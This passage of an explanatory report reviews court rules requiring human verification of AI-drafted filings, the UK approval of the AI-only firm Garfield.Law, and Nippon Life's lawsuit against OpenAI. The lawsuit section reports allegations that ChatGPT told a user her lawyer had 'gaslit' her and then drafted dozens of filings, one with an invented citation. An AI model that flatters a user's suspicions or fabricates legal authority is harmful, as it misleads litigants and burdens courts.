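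Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the Tenth Circuit has since adopted a rule requiring human review of all filings that use AI, which is unprecedented for a federal appeals court. Under the version proposed in September, lawyers and people representing themselves would have to certify that a person had checked whether every source existed, the quotations were accurate, and the citations and legal analysis were reliable. Possible penalties included fines, professional discipline, striking the filing, treating an issue as abandoned, and dismissing the appeal. The proposed rule could have taken effect as early as January 1, 2027.

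Florida's rule covers more citations. *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court amended the rule on May 28, 2026 to make lawyers certify that all the legal authorities they cite exist and are accurate. *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026) attributes the change to concern about hallucinations, but the duty applies whether or not anyone used AI. This helps when several people work on a brief, because the lawyer who signs it may not know which passages came from a model.

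Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's courts require lawyers and self-represented people to independently verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produces. Those who don't may lose their case.

Courts disagree about whether lawyers must disclose that they used AI. New York's courts don't require disclosure, but they expect lawyers to verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, require a disclaimer on filings prepared with AI, as WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports.

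Disclosure helps judges most when few filings use AI. Suppose that 10% of filings use it and contain half of all the bad citations. A judge who checked only those filings could find half of the bad citations with a tenth of the work. If 90% of filings use AI, disclosure hardly narrows the search. A duty to verify citations remains useful however common AI becomes, although a signed certificate doesn't prove that anyone checked them.

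### Garfield AI

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process, up to trial. At launch it handled debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, and was considering taking on small claims over housing repairs next.

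Before approving the firm, the SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield can't propose case law, because the SRA considers this a high-risk area for language models. Garfield takes each step only with the client's approval, and the firm monitors the system, overseeing claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry insurance.

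The client's approval prevents Garfield from acting without permission, but it does little to ensure that the work is legally correct. A shopkeeper who is owed £3,000 can confirm the amount and the customer's name, but she probably can't tell whether the claim form states a valid claim. Catching legal errors depends on the firm's own checks, which the solicitors have a strong reason to make because they are liable. Excluding case law also removes one source of invented citations, though a client will need other help if the debtor raises a defense that depends on a court decision.

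Garfield is close to a level 5 service because clients deal directly with the AI, but solicitors are still answerable for it. The SRA's announcement describes safeguards for one kind of case and does not mention any exam score.

The SRA has since authorized another AI-enabled firm, LawFairy, according to the International Bar Association's *Future of law*. The same article describes reforms in Utah and Arizona that allow new kinds of legal businesses, including technology-based ones. Some Canadian provinces have "sandboxes," programs in which companies can test new legal services under controlled conditions. If regulators collect and publish the results, such programs could provide evidence that exams can't, like how many customers miss a deadline or lose a valid claim.

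### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A company that offers legal help through a chatbot may also be accused of practicing law without a license. California's state bar sent DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice on that ground in June 2023. On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) made a similar accusation against OpenAI in a federal complaint in Illinois.

The dispute began after a woman settled a disability claim against the insurer, Nippon Life, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts Nippon's allegations that she gave ChatGPT her correspondence with the lawyer and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that it said he had. Nippon also alleges that she then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, at least one of which contained an invented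 citation.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois.

Nippon mentions the bar exam score only in passing in its complaint, writing that ChatGPT passed the UBE with a score of 297 but isn't licensed to practice anywhere in the United States. GPT-4 earned that score, but the distinction probably makes no difference to the licensing claim. A law graduate with a perfect score also breaks the law if she takes clients before a state admits her, even if her advice is excellent.

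In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Nippon Life's suit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practice law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) adds that OpenAI blames users who misuse the chatbot to file faulty motions. Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it makes.

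Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT for improving access to justice while denying that the chatbot can have the knowledge or intent needed for some of Nippon's claims. These positions can be consistent, since a book of legal forms also helps people without intending anything. But ChatGPT allegedly wrote motions for one woman's case, whereas a book gives every reader the same text. Nippon's complaint cites an Illinois Supreme Court definition of legal practice that includes preparing court papers and advising clients.

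The suit was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish wrote about the arguments over dismissal. Even a ruling for OpenAI might not settle whether companies can offer legal advice through chatbots in Illinois. Kalish points out that Nippon sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the later 1917 state law that specifically bars corporations from providing legal services.

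### Where an exam score fits

These requirements concern different things, and an exam score is relevant to only some of them.

| Source of the requirement | What it requires | What a bar exam score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's DoNotPay order | Evidence that each advertising claim is true | Support for a claim about exam questions |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Understanding of the tool, and checking suited to the task | Some information about general legal knowledge |
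| Court rules | A person's check of the filing | Nothing |
| SRA's approval of Garfield | Limits on tasks, supervision, responsible solicitors and insurance | Little, since the safeguards concern how the firm operates |
| State licensing laws | A license | For a human applicant, one of several conditions |

A lawyer can check a better model's work faster because there are fewer errors to correct, but she must still check it. The Tenth Circuit's proposal would have required the same certificate from a lawyer regardless of her model's score on the MBE.

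Opinion 512 lets lawyers check a tool's work less when they have good reason to trust it on a particular task. But the ABA doesn't say how accurate the tool must be or how many documents a lawyer should test. A firm that wants to read only some of its contracts has to decide both for itself, and it may have to defend those decisions if a client loses money because of a clause nobody read.
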